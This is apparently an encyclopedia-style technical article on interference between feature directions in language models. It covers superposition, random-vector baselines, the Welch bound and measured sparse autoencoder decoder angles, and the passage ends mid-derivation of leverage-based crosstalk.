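# Near-orthogonality and interference between feature directions in language models

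## Feature directions, superposition and crosstalk

Interference, or crosstalk, occurs in a neural network when the presence of one property of the input disturbs the network's internal reading of another. Language models seem to represent a very large number of properties of a text, and the leading account is that each property has its own direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions holds at most 1,000 directions that are all orthogonal (at right angles) to one another. A model that represents more than 1,000 properties in that space has to let some directions overlap, which causes interference. In high-dimensional spaces the overlaps can be small, which is why researchers speak of near-orthogonality.

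### Activations as sums of directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every possible next token. The long lists of numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Almost all current language models are transformers, and the most important activations in a transformer belong to the residual stream, a vector at each token position that is updated layer by layer. The vector starts as a code for the token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all earlier layers.

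*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this picture and pointed out how crowded the stream must be. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer (one of the two kinds of layer in a transformer) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons before that point outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, as do the neurons after it, and all of them pass information through the stream. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status. If the whole space were rotated, and every weight matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave identically. So there is little reason to expect one coordinate per property, and directions are the more natural unit.

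A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a fixed feature direction, and when the feature is present the activation contains some multiple of that direction. With $W_i$ for the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ for its strength, the activation is a weighted sum:

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n$$

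Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Nearly all other features would have zero strength at that token, a condition called sparsity. Only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear, so the features themselves can be complicated functions of the text.

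To read a feature back, one takes the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This requires little computation from a model, since a neuron in the next layer takes the inner product of the stream with its own weights before applying a nonlinear function.

The linear representation hypothesis does not hold for every feature, and angles between feature directions are meaningful only for features that have a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list many that do, including sentiment and the latitude and longitude of places, and others that don't. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. Whether a feature has a direction can also depend on how one defines it. In a model of the board game Othello, linear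 readouts classified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

### Cosine similarity and crosstalk

The usual measure of overlap between two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is their inner product after both are scaled to length one. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it scales to (0.6, 0.8), and its cosine similarity with (1, 0) is 0.6. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are orthogonal, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

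Suppose (1, 0) is the direction of feature A and (0.6, 0.8) is the direction of feature B. If a text has B at strength 1 and lacks A, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reading along A's direction should be 0, but crosstalk from B makes it 0.6.

For many features at once, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split a reading into three parts. If $v_i$ is the vector that reads feature $i$, then

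$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot W_i)\,x_i \;+\; \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j \;+\; v_i \cdot \xi$$

The first term is the signal, the sum is the crosstalk, and $\xi$ is the part of the activation that the listed features don't account for. A term in the sum is nonzero only if its feature is active and that feature's direction overlaps with the one being read. If few features are active at a time, most of these terms are zero.

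A simple example has three features in a plane, whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Every pair has a cosine similarity of −½. Activating one feature at strength 1 therefore lowers the reading of each of the other two by ½.

| Active features | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
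| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If feature strengths are never negative, a negative reading can only be crosstalk, and a model can remove it with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. When only one feature is active, the ReLU makes recovery exact, so two dimensions can hold three features without error. When two are active, the model recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, the activation is the same as when none are, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases, as Shi and colleagues note.

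### Superposition and the toy model

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made the idea central to this field. An $n$-dimensional space has only $n$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues reasoned from this that if features are sparse, a network could represent many more of them with a little crosstalk. To test whether training produces this tradeoff, they built a network small enough to inspect completely.

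The input to the toy model is a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into a hidden vector $h = Wx$ with fewer than $n$ coordinates, so the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. The same matrix, transposed, reads each feature back along its own direction. The model then adds a bias $b$, which is one adjustable number per feature, and applies a ReLU:

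$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring the output $x'$ close to $x$, weighting errors on some features more than others. In the trained model, the matrix $W^T W$ holds the inner product of every pair of feature directions. A diagonal entry is the squared length of one direction, close to 1 if the model fully represents the feature and 0 if the model has dropped it. The off-diagonal entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the interference, which is how much one unit of feature $j$ changes the reading of feature $i$. For the three features in the plane, $W^T W$ has 1 on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else.

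Without the ReLU, a trained model with n dimensions gives the n most important features orthogonal directions and drops the rest. In that linear version, the squared off-diagonal entries add directly to the loss, and representing an extra feature never reduces the loss enough to offset its interference. With the ReLU, the model can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it represented two in orthogonal directions and dropped three, as in the linear case. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. When only one feature is active, the ReLU alone removes negative interference. But neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about +0.31,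 and the ReLU alone does not remove the resulting positive crosstalk, though a negative bias can help.

Shi and colleagues calculated how much superposition can reduce error in a simple case. Take two features, each present with probability $p$ at strength 1, and a hidden vector with a single coordinate. A model that stores one feature and ignores the other has an expected squared error of $p$. A model that stores them in opposite directions, as $x_1 - x_2$, and reads them with a ReLU makes errors only when both are present, so its expected squared error is $2p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is 0.0002 rather than 0.01. But the best linear readout of the same coordinate explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A large amount of crosstalk in a linear measurement therefore doesn't establish that crosstalk impairs the model's own computation.

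Superposition is a popular idea, but it is not settled whether real language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise without it, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Researchers also disagree about whether overlap between features is a defect. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports experiments in which interference between features that tend to occur together can help a network reconstruct them. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that models use alignment between related features to encode how they are related.

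### The directions that researchers can measure

In the toy model, the feature directions are the columns of $W$. In a real language model the feature directions are unknown, so measurements use decoder vectors from sparse autoencoders, unembedding vectors and probe directions as substitutes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It has a large number of units, or latents. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the latent responds to an activation $h$, and a decoder vector, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction in proportion to that response:

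$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function, $a$ is the list of responses and the $b$ terms are biases. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while keeping the number of active latents low, and it needs no labels. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, researchers hope that the decoder vectors, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, will converge to those directions. The dictionaries can be large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the small open model Gemma-2-2B, or 32 latents for every dimension.

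This hope often fails in tests where the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. SAE errors can also bias the angles between decoder vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE five exactly orthogonal features, one of which tended to appear alongside each of the other four. Two features were active on average. When they limited the SAE to 1.8 active latents, it mixed part of the fifth feature's direction into the latents for the other four. Those four decoder vectors therefore overlapped, although the true directions did not. A positive cosine similarity between two decoder vectors can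 thus come from the SAE rather than the model.

The final matrix in a transformer contains an unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the final activation. These vectors are part of the model's weights, so the angles between them can be computed exactly rather than estimated. However, each vector represents something narrower than a feature, because it measures only support for a particular next token. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying theory about this last step to earlier layers.

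To get a probe direction, researchers collect activations from inputs with and without some property. They then either fit a linear classifier, often logistic regression, and keep its weights, or subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Both methods produce a list of numbers of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are different kinds of object. A difference of averages is a displacement that can be added to an activation, while classifier weights are used to compute a score from an activation. Switching to coordinates that double every value along one axis doubles the displacement along that axis and halves the corresponding weight. Cosine similarities also change, so any reported angle depends on the choice of coordinates and scale. A probe that works also shows only that the information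 is present, and the model may not use it.

The difference between adding a feature and reading it matters for every kind of measured direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give each feature two vectors, one that represents it in the activation and one that reads it out. Crosstalk depends on the overlap between one feature's reading vector and another feature's representation vector. In the earlier example, features A and B had directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading A with (1, −0.75) and B with (0, 1.25) removes all crosstalk, even though the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. With more features than dimensions, choosing separate reading vectors can no longer remove all crosstalk, but Garg and colleagues constructed cases in which nearly parallel representation vectors still cause little interference. These cases do not occur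 when both sets of vectors have lengths close to one. Angles between decoder vectors are therefore fairly indirect evidence about crosstalk.

So none of the three substitutes is a known true feature direction, and three separate questions about interference need evidence. The first is how close to orthogonal the measured directions are compared with random directions of the same number and dimension, because small overlaps would be unremarkable if chance alone produced them. The second is whether models suppress the remaining crosstalk, for instance with nonlinear functions and biases, as the toy model does. The third is whether crosstalk can be observed directly in the activations or weights of a trained language model.

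## What chance and geometry predict for the angles

The random baseline for a set of measured directions is the distribution of cosine similarities among the same number of random vectors of the same dimension. In the simplest baseline, the vectors are isotropic, meaning they are equally likely to point in any direction.

### Random unit vectors

Take two independent random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between them, so one can rotate it until the first vector is (1, 0, ..., 0). The cosine similarity is then simply the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of the second vector's coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be $1/d$. So

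$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\cos\theta] = \frac{1}{d}$$

and the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is $1/\sqrt{d}$. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) derives both values in much the same way. In 768 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 model, the typical overlap is 0.036. That corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees.

The exact probability density of the cosine similarity $z$ is proportional to $(1 - z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ (*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, 2026, appendix). For small $z$, this is very close to a Gaussian with variance $1/d$. Cai, Fan and Jiang proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) that the distribution of all pairwise angles in a large set of random vectors also approaches a Gaussian centred on 90 degrees as the dimension grows,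 no matter how fast the number of vectors grows with it. The approximation is already good in five dimensions.

The largest overlap grows with the number of vectors, although the typical overlap doesn't. For example, 24,576 random vectors in 768 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, have overlaps with a standard deviation of about 0.036. A Gaussian variable falls more than 4.1 standard deviations from its mean about once in 24,000 draws. Each vector has 24,575 others to overlap with, so its largest overlap is about 4.1 × 0.036, or 0.15. The whole set contains about 302 million pairs, and the most extreme of that many draws is about 5.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the largest overlap over all pairs is about 0.21.

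The same calculation for 73,728 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, gives smaller numbers:

| Overlap (absolute cosine similarity) | 24,576 vectors, 768 dimensions | 73,728 vectors, 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| One vector's largest overlap with any other | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Largest over all pairs | 0.21 | 0.13 |

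So if someone searches a dictionary for a feature's nearest neighbour and finds a cosine similarity of 0.15 in 768 dimensions, chance is enough to explain it. For two features picked in advance, the same value would be more than four standard deviations from zero and would need another explanation.

Cai and colleagues also found that when the logarithm of the number of vectors $n$ is small compared with $d$, the square of the largest overlap is roughly $(4\ln n - \ln\ln n)/d$, with a random correction that stays bounded as $n$ grows. Because the number of vectors enters only through its logarithm, going from 24,576 vectors to a million in 768 dimensions raises the largest overlap only from about 0.21 to about 0.25. This slow growth is why a space can hold exponentially many almost orthogonal directions, the fact Elhage and colleagues started from. The directions don't need careful arrangement,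 since random ones are already almost orthogonal.

### The Welch bound

A model could in principle do better than chance by spreading its feature directions out. The usual measure of this spread is coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two vectors in a set. When there are more vectors than dimensions, coherence has a positive lower limit, which L. R. Welch published in 1974 for use in communications. Datta, Howard and Cochran give a short geometric proof in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009).

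Write the $n$ unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$ with $d$ rows. The matrix of all their inner products is $G = V^T V$. It has three useful properties:

- Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $n$.
- $V$ has only $d$ rows, so $G$ has rank at most $d$, and at most $d$ of its eigenvalues are nonzero. None are negative.
- The squares of all the entries of $G$ add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues.

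If $d$ numbers have a fixed sum of $n$, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to $n/d$, and is then $d(n/d)^2 = n^2/d$. So

$$\sum_{i,j} (v_i \cdot v_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n^2}{d}$$

The diagonal contributes $n$ to this sum. Subtracting it and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives the bound on the average:

$$\text{mean of } \cos^2\theta_{ij} \text{ over } i \neq j \;\;\ge\;\; \frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}$$

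The largest of a set of numbers is at least as big as their average, so the coherence is at least the square root of the right-hand side.

For 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions, that square root is 0.0355, and the typical overlap of random vectors is 0.0361, less than 2% higher. In general, the mean-square overlap of random vectors exceeds the floor by a factor of $(n-1)/(n-d)$. With two vectors per dimension, the factor is about 2, so a careful arrangement could halve the mean-square overlap. With 32 per dimension, the factor is 1.03, so a careful arrangement could reduce it by only about 3%.

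Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) argue in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that an average overlap close to the Welch floor doesn't show that training has found an efficient arrangement, because an unstructured random set gets that close too. They built seven random sets with the shapes of published dictionaries and calculated the mean-square crosstalk under the best linear readout of each. It was never more than 0.05% above the floor. Any excess over the floor under that readout arises because the features share the dimensions unevenly, which they measure with a statistic called leverage.

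A set of vectors can attain the floor for the average without attaining the bound on the maximum. It attains the floor when the $d$ nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, which roughly means that the vectors cover the space evenly. It attains the bound on the maximum only if every pair also has the same absolute cosine similarity. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane satisfy both conditions, and their coherence equals the bound of ½. The pentagon from the toy model satisfies only the first. Its pairs have cosine similarities of either +0.31 or −0.81, and the squares average 0.375, which is the floor for five vectors in two dimensions. But its coherence is 0.81, while the Welch bound is 0.61. No five directions in a plane have lower coherence than the pentagon, because five lines through a point always include two that are at most 36 degrees apart.

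No formula gives the lowest possible coherence for large sets, so people search for good arrangements numerically. *Game of Sloanes* (2019), a paper on the best known packings, calls a set that attains the minimum a Grassmannian frame. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed an approximate one with 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, reaching a coherence of 0.066 after six hours on a data-centre GPU. The same number of random vectors would have a coherence of about 0.215, and the Welch bound is 0.036. The packing's coherence is therefore less than a third of that of random vectors, but its typical overlap can't be more than about 1% lower than theirs.

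The optimisation removes the largest overlaps between vectors. About 7% of pairs in a random set of this size have an absolute cosine similarity above 0.066, and no pairs in the packing do. Evidence that models arrange their features to minimise interference would therefore have to be an absence of large overlaps, because the average can hardly change. Fel and colleagues built the packing to judge a dictionary of visual features from DINOv2, a vision model. That dictionary had more large overlaps than random vectors do, so it was further from the packing than a random set is.

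### How crosstalk adds up

An overlap of 0.036 looks harmless, but a reading picks up crosstalk from every active feature at once. Suppose that $k$ features are active at strength 1 in independent random directions, and that one reads some other, inactive feature along its own direction. The reading should be 0. It is instead the sum of $k$ random overlaps, each with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance $k/d$ and standard deviation

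$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

The overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of $k$ rather than with $k$.

Whether crosstalk of this size matters depends on how many features could be misread. Suppose a feature counts as present when its reading is above ½. For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, the table shows how many inactive features would be wrongly counted as present, on average, under the Gaussian approximation.

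| Active features | Standard deviation of crosstalk | Inactive features read as present |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | fewer than 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 24 |
| 50 | 0.26 | about 610 |
| 100 | 0.36 | about 2,000 |

The change between 10 and 20 active features is abrupt because the tail of a bell curve falls off so quickly. With 50 active features, crosstalk would push only about one of them below ½ but would cause about 610 false positives, because far more features are inactive than active. A model with random feature directions would therefore need protection mainly against false positives, and raising the threshold for "present" is an obvious way to provide it.

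### Every input or almost every input

The calculation above is for a typical input. A stricter requirement is that the readings be accurate for every combination of $k$ active features. Garg and colleagues solved this problem up to a factor of about $\log k$. In their setting, at most $k$ of the $n$ features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, and every reading must be within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true strength.

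One way to meet the requirement is to keep every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$. Then even if all $k$ contributions have the same sign, they total less than $\varepsilon$. Random vectors keep all their overlaps below a limit $\mu$ once $d$ is a modest multiple of $(\ln n)/\mu^2$. Substituting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives a dimension proportional to

$$\frac{k^2 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of features can grow exponentially with the dimension, but the number that can be active together grows only with the square root of the dimension.

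Garg and colleagues also proved that no linear readout can do much better. Like the proof of the Welch bound, their argument uses the rank of a matrix. This matrix records how strongly each feature's readout responds to every feature, and its rank is at most $d$. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, every large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. By Turán's theorem, a result from graph theory, some feature then receives that much crosstalk from each of at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign, so an input that activates only $k$ of those features, at full strength, produces an error above $\varepsilon$. To avoid such errors, $d$ must grow at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$.

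The dimension has to be this large because the readouts are linear. Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that a dimension proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ is enough to recover every sparse input exactly if the decoder can be more complex. One such decoder searches for the list of strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation. A single neuron can't run this search. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout doesn't help in the worst case, because they can't reverse the order of two scores. If no threshold on the linear score separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, no threshold will separate them after the ReLU.

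But the worst case may be very rare. With 24,576 features there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose ten of them, and a model will only ever process a tiny fraction. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked instead what dimension is sufficient for a fixed set of active features to be readable with high probability, if the feature directions are random. The crosstalk in one reading then has a variance of at most $k/d$, and the probability that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2k}$. Adding up this probability over all $n$ features and requiring the total to stay below $\delta$ gives, in the absence of other noise,

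$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)$$

which grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^2$.

The difference is large at realistic sizes. With 24,576 features, a tolerance of ½ and a failure probability of 1%, the construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs about 19,900 dimensions for 10 active features and 79,400 for 20, while Vompa's formula gives about 1,230 and 2,470. However, the 1% refers to different things. In Garg and colleagues' worst-case construction, it is the chance of drawing a bad set of directions, and a good set works for every input. In Vompa's formula, it is the chance that a given set of active features is misread somewhere, so even a good set of directions may fail for some inputs.

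Vompa's formula is also somewhat conservative. He ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many settings, with up to 512 dimensions, 4,096 features and 24 active features. As failures became rarer, the measured failure rate approached a Gaussian estimate like the one used in the table above.

Training rewards low average error on ordinary text, so the linear growth seems the better guide to how many features a language model could use at once. The quadratic result is more relevant to someone deliberately searching for inputs that cause errors. The weak point of the typical-case argument is its assumption that the directions are random and independent of which features occur together. If features that often occur together also have overlapping directions, their contributions will not cancel, and the $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate will be too low. Vompa describes the connection to language models as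 speculative. He also suggests that models might decode features in several steps over successive layers, in which case they could pack features more densely than a standard SAE, with its single-step encoder, could detect.

### Representation vectors and readout vectors

So far each feature has been read along its own direction. The lower bound that Garg and colleagues proved also applies to separate readout vectors, which can remove the crosstalk between two overlapping features, as in the earlier example of features A and B. In their own example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each feature's readout vector is orthogonal to the other's representation vector, so both readings are exact.

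With many features, each feature's representation vector $a_i$ must be nearly orthogonal to every other feature's readout vector $b_j$. The angles between the representation vectors themselves don't affect the crosstalk.

If two unit representation vectors have cosine similarity $c$, a separate readout vector that removes the crosstalk between them must have length at least $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This is 1.25 at $c = 0.6$ and about 7 at $c = 0.99$. A longer readout vector amplifies everything else in the activation, including noise and any other features it overlaps with. This is roughly why representation vectors can't be nearly parallel when both they and the readout vectors must have lengths close to one.

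Without a limit on length, the angles between representation vectors can be almost arbitrarily misleading. Garg and colleagues start from a set of nearly orthogonal vectors $c_i$, plus two further vectors $a^*$ and $b^*$ that are nearly orthogonal to the set and to each other. They then define

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$$

With $\lambda = 3$, every pair of representation vectors has a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because they all share the large component $3a^*$. The readout vectors barely respond to that component, so crosstalk can still be small if the starting vectors are close enough to orthogonal. Each feature's readout and representation vectors are also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Someone who measured only the cosines between the $a_i$ would wrongly conclude that the features interfere strongly.

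The Welch floor still applies when features have separate readout vectors. Borobia and colleagues show that the rank argument holds with $b_i \cdot a_j$ in place of $v_i \cdot v_j$ in the matrix of inner products, as long as each feature's own reading has the correct scale, $b_i \cdot a_i = 1$. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, root-mean-square crosstalk per active unit feature is therefore at least 0.0355 for any linear readout scaled this way. The scale condition is necessary because shrinking every readout vector would reduce the crosstalk and the signal equally.

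Garg and colleagues treat an SAE's decoder vectors as representing features and its encoder vectors as reading them out. On this view, the inner products between one latent's encoder vector and another's decoder vector would measure crosstalk more directly than the angles between decoder vectors, which most studies report.

### When the isotropic baseline misleads

Activations in language models don't spread evenly over all directions. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the average cosine similarity between a model's hidden states for unrelated questions was above 0.90 in several models of the Qwen family, whereas evenly spread activations would average close to 0. A similarity of 0.9 between two activations in these models is therefore no evidence that the inputs have anything in common, and the study subtracts each model's own baseline before comparing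 similarities.

Part of this effect comes from a component that all the activations share, much like the vector $a^*$ above. Subtracting the average activation removes it. But some directions usually still have much more variance than others, and this also raises the overlaps that chance produces. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance matrix $S$. The average of $(u \cdot v)^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$, where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the average squared length of each vector is $\mathrm{tr}(S)$. If the lengths don't vary too much, then

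$$\text{mean of } \cos^2\theta \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}$$

The mean squared cosine is $1/d$, as before, when all $d$ directions have the same variance, but it can be far larger when they don't. Suppose 68 of 768 directions have ten times the standard deviation of the other 700. Then $\mathrm{tr}(S) = 68 \times 100 + 700 = 7{,}500$ and $\mathrm{tr}(S^2) = 68 \times 10{,}000 + 700 = 680{,}700$, so the mean squared cosine is about 0.012 and the typical overlap is 0.11 instead of 0.036. A cosine similarity of 0.3 would be more than eight standard deviations from zero under the isotropic baseline, but fewer than three under this one.

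The reciprocal of the formula is the participation ratio, a common measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies it to the residual stream and interprets it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same result. In the example it is about 83, so chance overlap in the 768-dimensional space is like that in an 83-dimensional one. Researchers normally subtract the mean before calculating the ratio, and this can change the result a great deal. In the text embeddings that *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) analyses, the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum.

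More complicated comparisons may have no formula for the overlap expected by chance, but simulation can estimate it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures the overlap between pairs of weight matrices instead of pairs of vectors. For the isotropic baseline, it generates 1,000 pairs of random matrices and finds an average overlap of 0.143. This is well above zero because the measure can't be negative and the matrices have many rows. For a baseline that reflects the data, it stretches the random matrices along the directions in which the activations vary most before computing the overlaps in the same way.

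A covariance-matched baseline can't tell us anything about the vectors' mean squared cosine similarity if the covariance comes from the vectors themselves. If $S$ is the average of $v_i v_i^T$ over the measured unit vectors, then $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$ equals that mean, apart from the contribution of each vector's overlap with itself. The measured average will then match the baseline whatever the vectors are. One solution is to take the covariance from somewhere else, such as the model's activations. Another is to keep the vectors' own covariance and look at the largest overlaps, which it doesn't determine.

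Both baselines have limitations. Cai and colleagues note that the distribution of angles and the smallest angle can both be used to test whether points are spread evenly over a sphere. Comparing feature directions with the isotropic baseline is such a test, and they could fail it for reasons unrelated to how particular features relate to each other. For example, Fel and colleagues suggest that an SAE that minimises squared error may place more of its decoder vectors in the directions where activations vary most. A baseline matched to the activations allows for this, but it could also hide a real effect. A model that crowds its features into a few directions will have more interference than one that spreads them out, whether or not its activations are concentrated in the same directions.

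## Measured angles between sparse autoencoder decoder vectors

SAE decoder vectors overlap more than random vectors do. The excess can be several-fold when measured by raw cosine similarity, but only a few per cent under the best linear readout. It is unclear how much of the excess comes from the language model, because the SAE's training also affects the angles.

### Early comparisons with random vectors

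The first comparisons were informal. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer language model. The SAE reconstructed the activations of the layer's 2,048 neurons instead of the residual stream, so its decoder vectors have 2,048 coordinates. In a comment on the post, a reader set aside the roughly 60% of latents that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and compared the decoder vectors of the rest. Their cosine similarities had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002, whereas random vectors would have a variance of 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. The typical overlap was therefore about 0.045 instead of 0.022, which is what random vectors would have in 500 dimensions.

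This result has two weaknesses. A bug in Nanda's code meant the decoder vectors weren't kept at length one during training, which may have affected what the SAE learned. The coordinates are also individual neurons, and nearly all the decoder vectors were more concentrated on particular neurons than random vectors would be. Two latents that rely on the same neurons will tend to overlap. The reader still found an excess after leaving out the vectors that a few neurons dominated, but weaker concentration in the remaining vectors could also cause one.

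An early comparison on the residual stream of GPT-2 small had a similar result. It used an SAE that Joseph Bloom had trained on the stream just before layer 10, and measured each decoder vector's largest, 10th largest and 100th largest overlaps with the others. All three were well above the corresponding values for random vectors. A few near-duplicates would not raise the 100th largest overlap, so its excess suggests that many latents have a large group of neighbours closer than expected by chance.

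*Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Bimodal* (Huben, 2023) compared decoder vectors across six SAEs with between 256 and 8,192 latents, all trained on the same 128 neurons of a tiny transformer. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, Huben found the most similar decoder vector in a larger one. The similarities clustered near 1 and near 0.3, and those below 0.5 had almost the same distribution as the best matches between two random dictionaries. The Gaussian estimate for unrelated vectors agrees with the lower cluster, since it gives a best match of about 0.32 among 8,192 random vectors in 128 dimensions. Because these similarities are between vectors from different dictionaries, they are not by themselves evidence that the vectors within one dictionary are random.

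Huben compared dictionaries with each other, so the result doesn't show the angles within one dictionary, but it does affect how to interpret them. More than 90% of the latents in the smallest dictionary recurred in a larger one, but fewer than 25% of those in the 4,096-latent dictionary did. The latents that didn't recur might be unused, respond to noise, or represent real features that the larger dictionary missed. A statistic averaged over a whole large dictionary may therefore mostly describe latents that another training run wouldn't find.

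### Leverage and the best linear readout

Raw cosine similarities give the crosstalk from reading each feature along its own direction. Borobia and colleagues instead calculated the least crosstalk that any linear readout could achieve. Their calculation takes seconds per dictionary because it needs only the decoder matrix, not activations.

Let $V$ be the matrix whose $n$ columns are the decoder vectors, scaled to length one, in $d$ dimensions. The matrix $M = VV^T$ records how heavily the vectors use each direction of the space. The leverage of vector $i$ is

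$$h_i = v_i^T M^{-1} v_i$$

Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $d$, so their average is $d/n$. A vector has low leverage if many others point in similar directions, and a leverage of 1 if it lies outside the span of the others. For example, if the vectors are two copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), $M$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so the leverages are ½, ½ and 1.

To read feature $i$, one needs a vector $g$ that responds to it at the correct scale, $g \cdot v_i = 1$, and responds as little as possible to everything else. The sum of its squared responses to the other features is $g^T M g - 1$. Minimising this under the scale condition gives

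$$g = \frac{M^{-1}v_i}{h_i}, \qquad \text{total squared crosstalk} = \frac{1}{h_i} - 1$$

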